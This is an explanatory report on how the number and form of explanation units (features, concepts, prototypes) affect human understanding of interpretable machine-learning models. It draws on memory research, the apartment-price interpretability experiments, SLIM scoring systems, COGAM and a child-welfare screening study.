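# Units of explanation in interpretable models: features, concepts and prototypes, and how many people can use

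## What counts as a unit of explanation, and how many people can hold in mind

A machine-learning model takes in data about a case, such as a flat or a patient, and returns an output, such as a price or a risk. Many models do so many calculations that no person can follow them. Researchers in interpretable machine learning either build models simple enough to follow or add explanations to models that are not. An explanation can be, for example, a short list of the inputs that counted most, a set of if-then rules, a past case that resembles the new one, or a coloured map over an image. Every explanation consists of pieces, which a person has to take in and relate to each other to draw a conclusion. An *explanation unit*, or unit for short, is one such piece.

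Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked which units of explanation suit people, and in what numbers. They observed that researchers often declare a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few inputs, and then optimise within that class, based on little more than a feeling that they know an interpretable model when they see one. This gives no way to compare classes, for example to tell whether a model that uses few features (input variables) is easier to understand than one that uses few prototypes (example cases that each stand for a group).

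### Five factors

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed five properties of an explanation that might determine how well it serves people. They offered the list as hypotheses to test in inexpensive experiments on simplified tasks, and did not claim it was complete.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes explanations by the form and number of their units. A unit can be a raw feature, which is an input variable as the model receives it, such as a blood value or the brightness of a pixel. It can also be a derived feature, which is computed from raw features to mean something to the user, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases or "chair" for a collection of pixels. A third form is the prototype. The number and form of units depend on each other. A prototype carries much more information than a feature, and the paper leaves open whether people can handle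 the two in similar quantities.

Their third factor is compositional structure, the way an explanation organises its units. Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a reader has to process at one time, and an explanation can also define a new term from raw features and use it from then on. The fourth factor is interactions between units. A reader can consider each unit alone if the model only adds up contributions, but has to consider bedrooms and location together if an extra bedroom raises the price of a flat in the centre and lowers it in the suburbs. This factor also includes monotonicity. If a larger floor area never lowers the predicted price, a reader knows the direction of the effect without looking at anything else. The fifth factor is uncertainty, which covers how well people understand probabilities and procedures with a random element.

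How many units an explanation can have also depends on the reader's time and expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast bedside decisions, where someone must grasp an explanation quickly, with scientific work, where someone may spend hours on one. They also expect domain experts to accept somewhat larger models than other people would.

### One prediction in three forms

Counting units of explanation is harder than it sounds, as a hypothetical case shows. A hospital's model predicts that a patient discharged today will probably be readmitted within thirty days. A clinician could get the reasons as features, concepts or prototypes.

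| Form | What the clinician reads | Units | Facts inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | Creatinine 2.3, potassium 5.6, haemoglobin 9.6; admissions on 4 February, 19 March and 2 May; lives alone; missed two clinic visits; no phone number on file | 9 | 9 |
| Derived features | Failing kidneys; frequent admissions; little support at home | 3 | 9, none of them visible |
| Prototype | "Resembles this former patient, who came back after twelve days", with that patient's record of 40 entries | 1 | 40 |

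The prototype has by far the fewest units but the most facts of the three explanations, and the clinician still has to find out which of the 40 entries made the two patients alike in the model's calculation. The derived features are compact, but they hide the values. Creatinine values of 2.3 and 6 both appear as "failing kidneys", so a clinician who would treat those two patients differently cannot tell which value this patient has.

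"How many units" is ambiguous in a second way, which causes trouble in later comparisons. It can mean the *vocabulary size*, the number of different units available to a model or method, or the *explanation size*, the number a person sees in one explanation. The hospital's database might have 2,000 fields, any of which could appear in an explanation, while each explanation shows only nine. The vocabulary size is then 2,000 and the explanation size is nine. A clinician has to deal with nine units on every case. The effect of the larger vocabulary emerges over weeks, as unfamiliar terms keep appearing and somebody has to learn what each one means.

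Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew a related distinction for decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests that end in an output. The whole tree may grow far faster than the path any one case takes through it. A full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no tests contains 1,023 tests, but each case passes through only ten. The number of tests a reader has to follow therefore depends on whether they want to understand the whole model or its output for one case.

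### What the memory experiments measured

Writers who put a number on how much people can hold in mind usually choose seven. The number comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on how much people can take in. In one kind of experiment, a person hears a list once and repeats it. In the main study of this kind that Miller reports, people heard one item per second and could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words drawn from a set of a thousand.

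Miller was interested in how little memory span changed with the kind of item. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit 3.3 and a word from a set of 1,000 about ten. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed amount of information, they should manage only two or three words, but they managed five. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of items, nearly regardless of how much information each contains. He called such an item a *chunk*, a group that the person has learned to treat as one familiar thing.

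This implies a way around the limit, which Miller called recoding. Almost nobody can repeat the eighteen digits 101000100111001110 after one hearing. Split into threes, they read 101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110, and if each triple has a one-digit name from 0 to 7, the list becomes 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6, which is easy to repeat. Sidney Smith, whose experiment Miller describes, taught schemes of this kind to twenty people in five or ten minutes each. All the schemes lengthened the span for binary digits, but by less than the calculated amount. Miller attributed the gap to people losing part of the next group while still working out the last. After Smith drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, he reached about 40 binary digits.

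That result also applies to derived features. A good name for a group of facts can greatly reduce what a reader has to hold in mind, provided the reader knows the name so well that unpacking it takes no effort. But Smith's code was lossless, since a 5 always meant 101, whereas a reader can't recover the original facts from "failing kidneys".

Nelson Cowan (2001) later lowered the number in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, arguing that people hold only about four chunks when they cannot rehearse or group the items. Experience changes what goes into a chunk. In *Perception in Chess*, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a weaker player and a beginner, who then rebuilt them from memory. The master did far better than the others with positions from real games, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces were scattered at random.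 The difference therefore could not have come from better general memory; the master saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw single pieces. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, build on this idea in a computer model that learns categories of chess positions, literature and music.

In the hospital example, the number of chunks depends on both the clinician and the screen. A doctor who treated the former patient for years may remember that case, the prototype, as a single item, while a doctor from another ward sees 40 separate entries. Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about prototypes and features probably has a different answer for each doctor.

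Miller also warned against reading too much into the number seven. It turns up again in experiments where people identify single stimuli on one scale, but he suspected that this was a coincidence. The limit in those experiments depends on the amount of information rather than the number of items. Listeners can sort tones into about six pitches without error, and viewers can identify about five levels of brightness. This limit could matter for heat maps, where shades represent importance scores, though comparing two neighbouring shades is easier than naming one in isolation.

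### Three meanings of "chunk"

Research on explanations has borrowed the word and stretched it, so that two papers about "the number of chunks" may be counting different things.

In the psychology of memory, a chunk is a familiar group that a person holds as one item. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which a chunk is a collection of things in a specified configuration, such as the two parts of "black cat". It defines a concept as a set of things identified by the regularities they share, such as the many members of "cat". Derived features can work in either way. "Neurological disorder" works like a concept because it covers many diseases, of which a patient may have just one. "Little support at home" in the table works like a chunk because it stands for three facts that are true together.

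Doshi-Velez and Kim define "cognitive chunks" as the basic units of explanation, whether or not the reader finds them familiar. Elsewhere in the paper they use the phrase in nearly the psychological sense, for the way a user's experience groups pieces of information. Lage and colleagues, in experiments with rules, use the term more narrowly. Their explicit "cognitive chunk" is a new name that an explanation introduces for a combination of conditions. For example, an explanation might define "unstable" as a high creatinine together with two admissions this year, then use "unstable" in its rules. A reader who has just met that name is like Smith's twenty volunteers, and Lage and colleagues found that such names lengthened response times.

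From here on, this report uses *unit* in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense and *chunk* only in the psychological sense. A *defined term* is a name that an explanation introduces for a combination of conditions. In the machine-learning usage found in most of the experiments, a *concept* is a derived feature with a human name, such as "bed" or "red wing" in a photograph, that a model predicts from the data or locates in it.

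"Prototype" means different things in psychology and machine learning. In psychology, as Bennett and Gobet describe it, a prototype is an abstract summary, a set of characteristic features that no actual member needs to have in full. The rival theory holds that people store many specific instances, called exemplars, and compare new things with those. Machine-learning prototypes are usually real cases or pieces of them, so they are more like exemplars. Which theory better describes how people categorise is unsettled, so explanation by example isn't backed by an agreed theory of how people think. Exemplar theory did better in many experiments with artificial categories that were hard to learn, but Bennett and Gobet report that the advantage did not carry over to a large study of natural images.

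### When the explanation stays on the screen

Miller's volunteers heard a list once and could not go back to it, whereas a clinician can reread an explanation on a screen. The clinician has to remember only what the current step requires, so neither seven nor four is a ceiling on the number of lines. The limits proposed for displayed explanations are accordingly higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues, working with visual concepts, put the upper limit at 32.

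A display does not remove every limit, though, because some steps require people to consider several pieces at once. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested this by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on a second, while in a four-way interaction it depends on three others together, so people cannot split the problem into smaller ones and solve them in turn. People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they performed at chance with five-way ones. Because the graphs displayed the data, the difficulty was in relating the variables to each other rather than remembering them.

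Interactions between units, the fourth factor on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list, may therefore limit an explanation more than the number of units, the second factor. Adding up twenty separate contributions is tedious, but a patient reader only has to keep in mind the current line and a running total. The same reader may be unable to follow five variables that all modify one another, even though the explanation is much shorter. The first explanation would be four times as burdensome as the second if burden were measured only by the number of units.

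Cowan's estimate of four items is more relevant when people can no longer see the explanation, for example when a doctor reads a screen and then turns to the patient, or when a participant in an experiment studies a model's rules and later answers questions without them. Even then, people can rehearse and group what they have read, which Cowan's estimate excludes.

### Simulation

Experimenters test whether an explanation works by measuring how well people perform a task with it. The most common task is simulation, in which a person uses the explanation to predict the model's output.

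Simulatability has two versions. Lipton treats it as a property of a model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits are tight enough to settle many cases. No family of models passes automatically, since a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

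In the test Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Participants don't have to reproduce any calculation, so the test also applies to explanations of models that nobody could step through by hand. But people can predict well for the wrong reasons. If a model recognises birds accurately and a participant knows birds, the participant will predict most of its outputs with no explanation at all. A high score therefore means little unless a comparison group has taken the same test without the explanation.

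*ConSim* (2025) describes a typical procedure in three phases. The guesser, who can be a person or a language model, first receives a description of the task and possibly an explanation of the model being explained as a whole. The guesser then sees examples with that model's predictions and, optionally, explanations of individual predictions. Finally, the guesser sees new inputs without predictions and is scored on the share of the model's outputs guessed correctly. A language model is cheaper than human participants, but its input text stays available throughout, so its results are weak evidence of how many units people can hold in mind.

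Experiments score participants in different ways, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists. An earlier experiment measured the distance between a person's estimate and the model's actual output, while the paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. Most experiments record accuracy in one of these ways. Many also record response time, which can show extra effort even when everyone answers correctly, and some ask participants to rate the task's difficulty. These measures don't always change together. For example, a larger explanation may double response time without affecting accuracy, and then whether it is "too large" depends on how much time the user has.

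Some papers propose a limit without testing it experimentally. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that a person of normal cognition can grasp a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree with two levels and four end points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. The limit of two variables is far below the limit of 32 concepts, but it applies to grasping a whole model at once, whereas the 32-concept limit applies to using an explanation that stays in view.

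Simulatability mainly concerns the number of units and how they combine. The form of the units matters for decomposability, Lipton's term for the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense by itself. A model with three inputs named only x1, x2 and x3 could be perfectly simulatable and still explain nothing. Even when an input is easy to understand, its weight can be easy to misread. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

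### Counting units without people

Experiments with people take time and money, so much research scores explanations automatically. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose metrics for this and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. Its criterion for size is *parsimony*, which means that an explanation should be concise. The paper justifies this criterion by the limits of human mental capacity, citing Miller's paper among others.

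The simplest parsimony metric is a count, and what it counts depends on the explanation's format. For a decision tree, it may be the levels, tests or end points. For rules, it is usually the number of rules or of conditions per rule. Many explanations consist of attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each unit contributed to an output, and the count covers those that are nonzero or above some threshold. Examples are counted individually, and text is counted in words or sentences. For concepts, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest counting either those above a relevance threshold or all those the method tested. The first is an explanation size and the second comes close to a vocabulary size, so two papers could report "the number of concepts" for the same method and differ by a factor of a hundred.

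The patient's explanation has nine units if it uses raw features, three if it uses derived features and one if it uses the prototype. The review also mentions a measure that works for any format, the size of the explanation as a computer file. By that measure the prototype, with its 40 entries, would be the least parsimonious of the three instead of the most. Both are accepted measures of parsimony. Choosing between them means deciding whether people's mental effort depends on the number of units or the number of facts, which Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to test by experiment.

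Other authors have tried to account for the form of the units. Dembinsky and colleagues report that Nauta and colleagues (2023) use the term *covariate complexity* for how complex the features in an explanation are, with a few high-level concepts preferable to many fine-grained pieces. Dembinsky and colleagues limit parsimony to brevity and have no separate category for covariate complexity. They also exclude composition, the format in which an explanation presents its content, because they consider it impossible to measure without people. Their catalogue still covers a little structure, for instance with a metric of how far the rules in a set overlap, but the automatic scores mostly address one of the five factors, the number of units.

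Even for that factor, a researcher can show that one explanation is shorter than another without knowing whether either is short enough, because, as Dembinsky and colleagues observe, few of the metrics have a clear threshold for what counts as good. Parsimony also doesn't guarantee *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A method that named the same single concept for every input would be as parsimonious as possible, but its explanations would have almost no faithfulness.

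## Raw features in a price model with two inputs or eight

Automatic scores can rank explanations by size, but only experiments with people can show whether smaller ones are more useful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants saw a model that predicted apartment prices from either two or eight raw features, such as floor area. The researchers measured how well people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they corrected it when it was badly wrong.

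### Four presentations of the same prices

The apartments were sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. Eight features described each one: floor area, maintenance fee, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, total number of rooms, days on the market, distance from the subway and distance from a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results.

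Participants saw a model that used either all eight features or only the two most predictive, bathrooms and floor area. They saw either its coefficients or a black box, a diagram that showed which features went into the model but not how the model used them. Each of the four combinations had its own group, and a fifth group worked without a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

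If the eight-feature model had been more accurate, people might have followed it for that reason alone, so the researchers gave both versions the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area and fitted only the other six coefficients. Both versions explained 82% of the variance in prices. For practice and for the first ten test apartments, they used only apartments for which both versions predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

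The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. Apartment 11, a real one, had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and both versions overpriced it by different amounts. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions priced it at $1.5 million. It had no sale price to compare with, but the researchers were confident that this was far too high.

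### One apartment priced by hand

The instructions told participants to calculate the two-feature price by adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracting an adjustment of $260,000. The table applies the two-feature and eight-feature models to one of the typical test apartments. The larger model's six additional coefficients follow from the predictions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for each apartment.

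| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Two-feature model | Eight-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | +$350,000 | +$350,000 | +$350,000 |
| Floor area | 925 sq ft | +$1,000 | +$925,000 | +$925,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | +$90,000 | | +$90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 | | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 | | −$16,000 |
| Maintenance fee | $954 | −$110 | | −$104,940 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.173 | +$100,000 | | +$17,300 |
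| Miles to a school | 0.312 | +$100,000 | | +$31,200 |
| Adjustment | | | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| **Prediction** | | | **$1,015,000** | **$957,560** |
| **Shown as** | | | **$1.0 million** | **$1.0 million** |

The apartment sold for $925,000. The six extra features lower the prediction by only $57,440, which disappears in the rounding. Rounding hides their effect for all ten typical apartments, so participants who saw the eight-feature model could have ignored six of its rows and still predicted its output perfectly, though nobody told them this. This isolates the effect of the number of features, but the setup is unusual because extra features in a real model normally change some of its outputs.

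The eight-input version is also easier to misread. An extra bedroom seems to be worth $90,000, but it usually also adds one to the total number of rooms, which takes off $25,000. The coefficient for total rooms is negative because the room counts are correlated, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have taken it for a mistake. Some may also have wondered why the price rises with distance from the subway.

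### Predicting the model and following it

Participants simulated the visible two-feature model most accurately. Their average simulation error, the absolute difference between a participant's guess and the model's prediction, was lower than that of the other three groups with a model (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are usually considered statistically significant. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, about a tenth of the average apartment price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001).

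On the typical apartments, participants' own estimates were about equally far from the model's prediction whether they saw the visible two-feature model or the eight-feature black box (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The researchers had also predicted that people would follow a simple, visible model more closely, but the second experiment found no difference either (p = 0.63). The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could have missed a small one.

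A third experiment, with 1,000 participants, used another measure, *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.2).

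On typical apartments, people with any version of the model made smaller errors than people without one. But the model alone was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have made smaller errors by following it more closely.

This result is harder to interpret because every participant saw all eight feature values for each apartment, including those whose model used only two. People with the two-feature model could see a high maintenance fee and know that the model had ignored it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare this to the "broken leg problem", in which a model is good at predicting who will go to the cinema but someone knows that a particular person has a broken leg. Some participants may have overruled the two-feature model because they thought it had missed something, and this could have cancelled out any extra willingness to follow a simple model. An experiment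 that hid the six unused values might have a different outcome.

In both of the first two experiments, people who saw the visible eight-feature model had the largest simulation errors, strayed furthest from the model on typical apartments and made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers tested for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons, but chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern appeared in two separate samples. The differences in price accuracy were also small. In the first experiment, the largest difference between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, or 1% of the average price.

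The simulation test compared this group with the other three combined, one of which had the very easy two-feature display, so it doesn't show whether eight visible coefficients are worse than none. A direct comparison of the two eight-feature groups, calculated from the paper's variance tables, gives a t of roughly 2.0 in the first experiment and 2.7 in the second. Seeing the eight-feature model's coefficients thus seems to have made its output slightly harder to predict, whereas seeing the two-feature model's coefficients helped a great deal.

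### Noticing a bad price

People who saw the coefficients corrected the model's price for apartment 12 less than people with a black box did (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003; F is a related statistic for comparing groups). The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people catch mistakes, since anyone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 might realise that the model will overprice a tiny apartment with three of them. The average estimate in the visible two-feature group was $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's $1.5 million. The effect appeared again in the second experiment (p < 0.001). The number of features had no significant effect on these corrections in the first experiment and a barely significant one in the second.

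For apartment 11, the less extreme case, the four groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but people who saw coefficients ended up further from the actual sale price. People with no model came closer to that price than people with one.

In the third experiment, visible coefficients no longer did significant harm (p = 0.85 for apartment 12). Participants had estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the researchers thought this might matter for two reasons. First, people who have already studied an apartment may be more likely to remember that it is odd, even when the display is full of numbers. Second, anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may have affected the earlier experiments. People in those experiments gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess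 of the model's prediction, and those who understood the model best had guessed too high.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red message about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the message, participants who could see the coefficients again made smaller corrections, both for the 726-square-foot apartment (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) and for an even more unusual one of 350 square feet (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001). With the message, the difference was no longer significant for either the larger apartment (p = 0.996) or the smaller one (p = 0.1).

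Anchoring on one's own guess can't explain the fourth experiment, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. They mean that a crowded display draws attention away from the apartment, which they distinguish from load on working memory. But this display showed only two coefficients and an adjustment, so there was little to cause overload. The breakdown may also have made the price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each do come to $1,050,000. The red message fits both explanations, because it drew attention to the apartment and prompted people to reconsider the price. The researchers did not record where people looked or how they reasoned, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

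The researchers designed the traps by looking at the coefficients and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Visible coefficients can evidently help someone find a model's weaknesses, even if they don't help someone price one apartment after another. The paper suggests warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until users request them.

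These results all come from laypeople using a linear model in one domain. Estate agents might notice that three bathrooms are unusual in 726 square feet without a message pointing it out.

### Scoring systems that charge for each feature

Some methods limit the number of features in the model itself. Doctors often use scoring systems, in which they add up a few points for a patient's characteristics and compare the total with a threshold. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) describes SLIM, a method that learns such scores from data. Ustun and Rudin used it with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to create a screening score for sleep apnoea.

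SLIM looks for the whole-number coefficients λ that minimise

(1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ λ·xᵢ ≤ 0] + C₀‖λ‖₀ + ε‖λ‖₁

The first term is the share of the N training cases that the score misclassifies. Each case has features xᵢ and a true answer yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the bracket equals 1 when the score falls on the wrong side. ‖λ‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients, so C₀ is the penalty for each additional feature. If C₀ is 0.01, a score with three features that misclassifies 20% of patients totals 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. A score with four features that misclassifies 19.5% totals 0.195 + 0.04 = 0.235, so SLIM selects the one with three. It would select the four-feature score only if the fourth feature reduced the error by more than one percentage point.

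The last term in the objective of *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013) adds up the sizes of the coefficients. With a very small ε, the term mainly breaks ties. For example, coefficients of 2, 4 and 6 classify every patient exactly as 1, 2 and 3 do, so the term selects the smaller set. Older methods such as the lasso also shrink coefficients, but Ustun and colleagues point out that these methods do so mainly to improve accuracy and don't produce whole numbers.

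SLIM reduces vocabulary size and explanation size together, because a score with five features uses the same five for every patient. Judging by the apartment experiments, this should help most when someone has to work out the model's output by hand, as a doctor with a scoring card does. The experiments give much less reason to expect that doctors will trust a short score more or notice when it fails. A patient with an unusual combination of symptoms could present the same problem as apartment 12.

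### A curve takes longer to read than a slope

SLIM applies the same penalty to every feature, regardless of how the feature affects the output. This is reasonable in a linear model, where one number describes each effect. A generalised additive model, or GAM, also adds up a contribution from each feature, but the contribution can follow any curve. For example, floor area might add $1,200 per square foot up to 800 square feet, nothing more up to 1,200, and $700 per square foot after that. Floor area is one unit in both models, but its contribution takes more steps to work out in the GAM. For an apartment of 1,300 square feet, a reader of the GAM adds $960,000 for the first 800 square feet, nothing for the next 400, and $70,000 for the last 100. With the linear model, the same reader multiplies 1,300 by $1,000.

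*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) builds this difference into its method and compares three kinds of explanation. A sparse linear model takes the least mental effort but is the least accurate, a full GAM is the most accurate but takes the most effort, and Cognitive-GAM (COGAM) falls between them in effort while keeping most of the accuracy. According to *Human-centred explainable AI*, an NUS Computing article from the researchers' own university, COGAM straightens a GAM's curves step by step. A curve that becomes a straight line is shown as a single bar in a bar chart, and a curve that flattens to zero disappears.

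The method measures an explanation's load in "visual chunks", roughly the separate pieces of curve that a reader has to take in. It can then smooth away the pieces whose removal reduces accuracy least. NUS Computing reports that the researchers tested the result's accuracy and simplicity in a simulation study and two user studies with 400 participants. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) study a related measure, the number of kinks (peaks and troughs) in a curve.

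Doshi-Velez and Kim's fourth factor, which includes monotonicity, covers part of this, but their factors don't provide a way to weigh a bend in one feature's effect against an additional feature. A designer might be able to show either two features with one bend each or four features with straight effects for the same cognitive load. COGAM allows this trade because it counts pieces of curve rather than features.

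### The case for saying more

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, found evidence that shorter explanations are not always better. They varied the soundness and completeness of a system's explanations and studied people's mental models, which are the pictures people form of how a system works. An explanation is *sound* if everything in it is true of the system and *complete* if it covers everything the system does. Completeness did more than soundness to make people's mental models accurate, though very low soundness damaged trust. Participants who received certain additional kinds of information also found the explanations more worth the effort of reading.

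These results conflict less with the apartment experiments than they seem to. The visible two-feature display was short but complete, because the model used only two features. Kulesza and colleagues' finding is a reason not to leave things out when explaining a given model. Showing only the top two coefficients of the eight-feature model would be such an omission, though on screen it would look almost identical to a complete account of the two-feature model. A designer who wants a short explanation is therefore better off shortening the model itself, as SLIM does, if the shorter model is accurate enough.

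The findings still partly conflict, because the two eight-feature groups had the same model and the group with the more complete explanation was worse at predicting it. The experiments used different tasks. Predicting a price to the nearest $100,000 requires arithmetic, but people can form an accurate mental model of which information a system uses without doing any. Kulesza and colleagues also made explanations more complete by adding certain types of information, whereas the apartment experiments added more coefficients of the same type. Eight coefficients may be more tiresome to read than one coefficient and a sentence about the model's blind spots.

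### Concentration instead of a count

A count of features also doesn't show how unequal their contributions are. The two attribution lists below each give four features and their shares of the total.

| | Floor area | Bathrooms | Maintenance fee | Total rooms | Count | Entropy | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4 | 1.36 bits | 2.6 |
| List B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4 | 2 bits | 4 |

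A reader could summarise list A as "mostly floor area", but list B has no such summary. Entropy measures this difference. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the absolute size of feature i's attribution divided by the total of the absolute sizes. Entropy is zero if one feature accounts for everything and highest if all features contribute equally. 2 raised to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is 2.6 for list A.

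Entropy is most useful where a count is uninformative, as it is for text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the most common form of highlighting, which gives every token (a word or part of a word) its own importance score. A passage of 200 tokens then has up to 200 nonzero scores, even if the model's answer depends on a single name. Some methods score pairs of tokens to show that a word in a claim matches a word in the evidence, which would take a table of 40,000 entries for the same passage. Sun notes that isolated pairs can lack a coherent meaning, and that pairs of longer phrases represent the model's reasoning more naturally.

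Entropy can miss some of the work a reader has to do, as the apartment in the worked example shows. Without the fixed adjustment, the apartment's contributions have an entropy of 0.85 bits in the two-feature model and 1.88 bits in the eight-feature model, equivalent to 1.8 and 3.7 equally important features. Going from two features to eight therefore only about doubles the effective number, yet participants found the eight-feature version much harder to predict. A contribution of $17,300 hardly changes the entropy, but a reader has to multiply 0.173 by $100,000 to learn that they could have skipped it.

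The result also depends on the starting point for the attributions. In the table, floor area contributes $925,000 because the starting point is an apartment of zero square feet. If the starting point were a typical apartment of 925 square feet, the same floor area would contribute nothing, and the entropy would change even though the model and its prediction stayed the same.

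## Features rewritten for child-welfare screeners

People already understood the apartment model's inputs, such as bathrooms, but models in public services can have inputs like "role of child is sibling: FALSE", which readers have to decode before they can use them. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied how child-welfare workers in a Colorado county coped with such features. Zytek and other colleagues then worked out which properties make a feature usable and built software that rewrites explanations for their readers.

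### The screeners and their score

When someone reports suspected child abuse, screeners decide whether the county should investigate. Missing a case leaves a child in danger, and a needless investigation can do lasting harm to a family. In this county, a team spends five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing risk factors against protective factors, such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

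The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts that likelihood into a score from 1 to 20. The model was linear, like the one for apartments, but trained on 461 features.

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors for a year. In a practice session, three teams decided past cases with the model's score but no explanation. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their intuition, and one team wished they knew how the model had arrived at the score.

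The researchers then designed five displays. The main one was a table showing each factor's contribution to the score. The others let screeners change a child's details and see the new score, look up similar past cases, see which factors mattered most overall, or compare past children with the same score. Screeners objected to the similar cases because their profession discourages judging a case by its resemblance to earlier ones. Prototype explanations may therefore be unwelcome here even if they are easy to read.

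Twelve data or social scientists tested the remaining displays, and then 13 screeners did. They read seven case descriptions, each with a score and synthetic data about the child. Screeners called the table of contributions helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses. No other display exceeded 20.5%, and nobody listed overall importance as helpful.

### What confused people and what changed

One complaint was that the table listed too many factors. It had more than 400, many with almost no weight, so the researchers cut the default view to ten. The other complaints were about form.

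The model used the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age groups. An age group could contribute a lot while the number contributed nothing, which looked contradictory. The researchers merged such columns into one factor and added up their contributions. Participants also found "true" and "false" hard to interpret, so they changed labels like "child has siblings: False" to "child does not have siblings".

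Some of the vocabulary had already changed during the design work. Screeners were used to "factor" rather than "feature". Machine-learning researchers call anything that raises the score a "positive contribution", but a higher risk score is bad news to a screener. The display therefore used "risk" and "protective" instead.

Better wording could not fix every factor. The table showed two missing parental birth dates as strongly lowering the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective", one participant wrote. The participant understood the words but saw no reason for the effect.

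These studies are good evidence of what confused people, but weak evidence of how much the changes helped. Zytek and colleagues relied on comments and self-reported ratings, and did not compare the old wording with the new. They also could not measure whether anyone made better decisions, because the data were synthetic.

### Ten properties of a feature

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) combines the lessons from child welfare with those from projects in education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. It also reviews 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition or metric, and only one measured feature interpretability directly in a user study.

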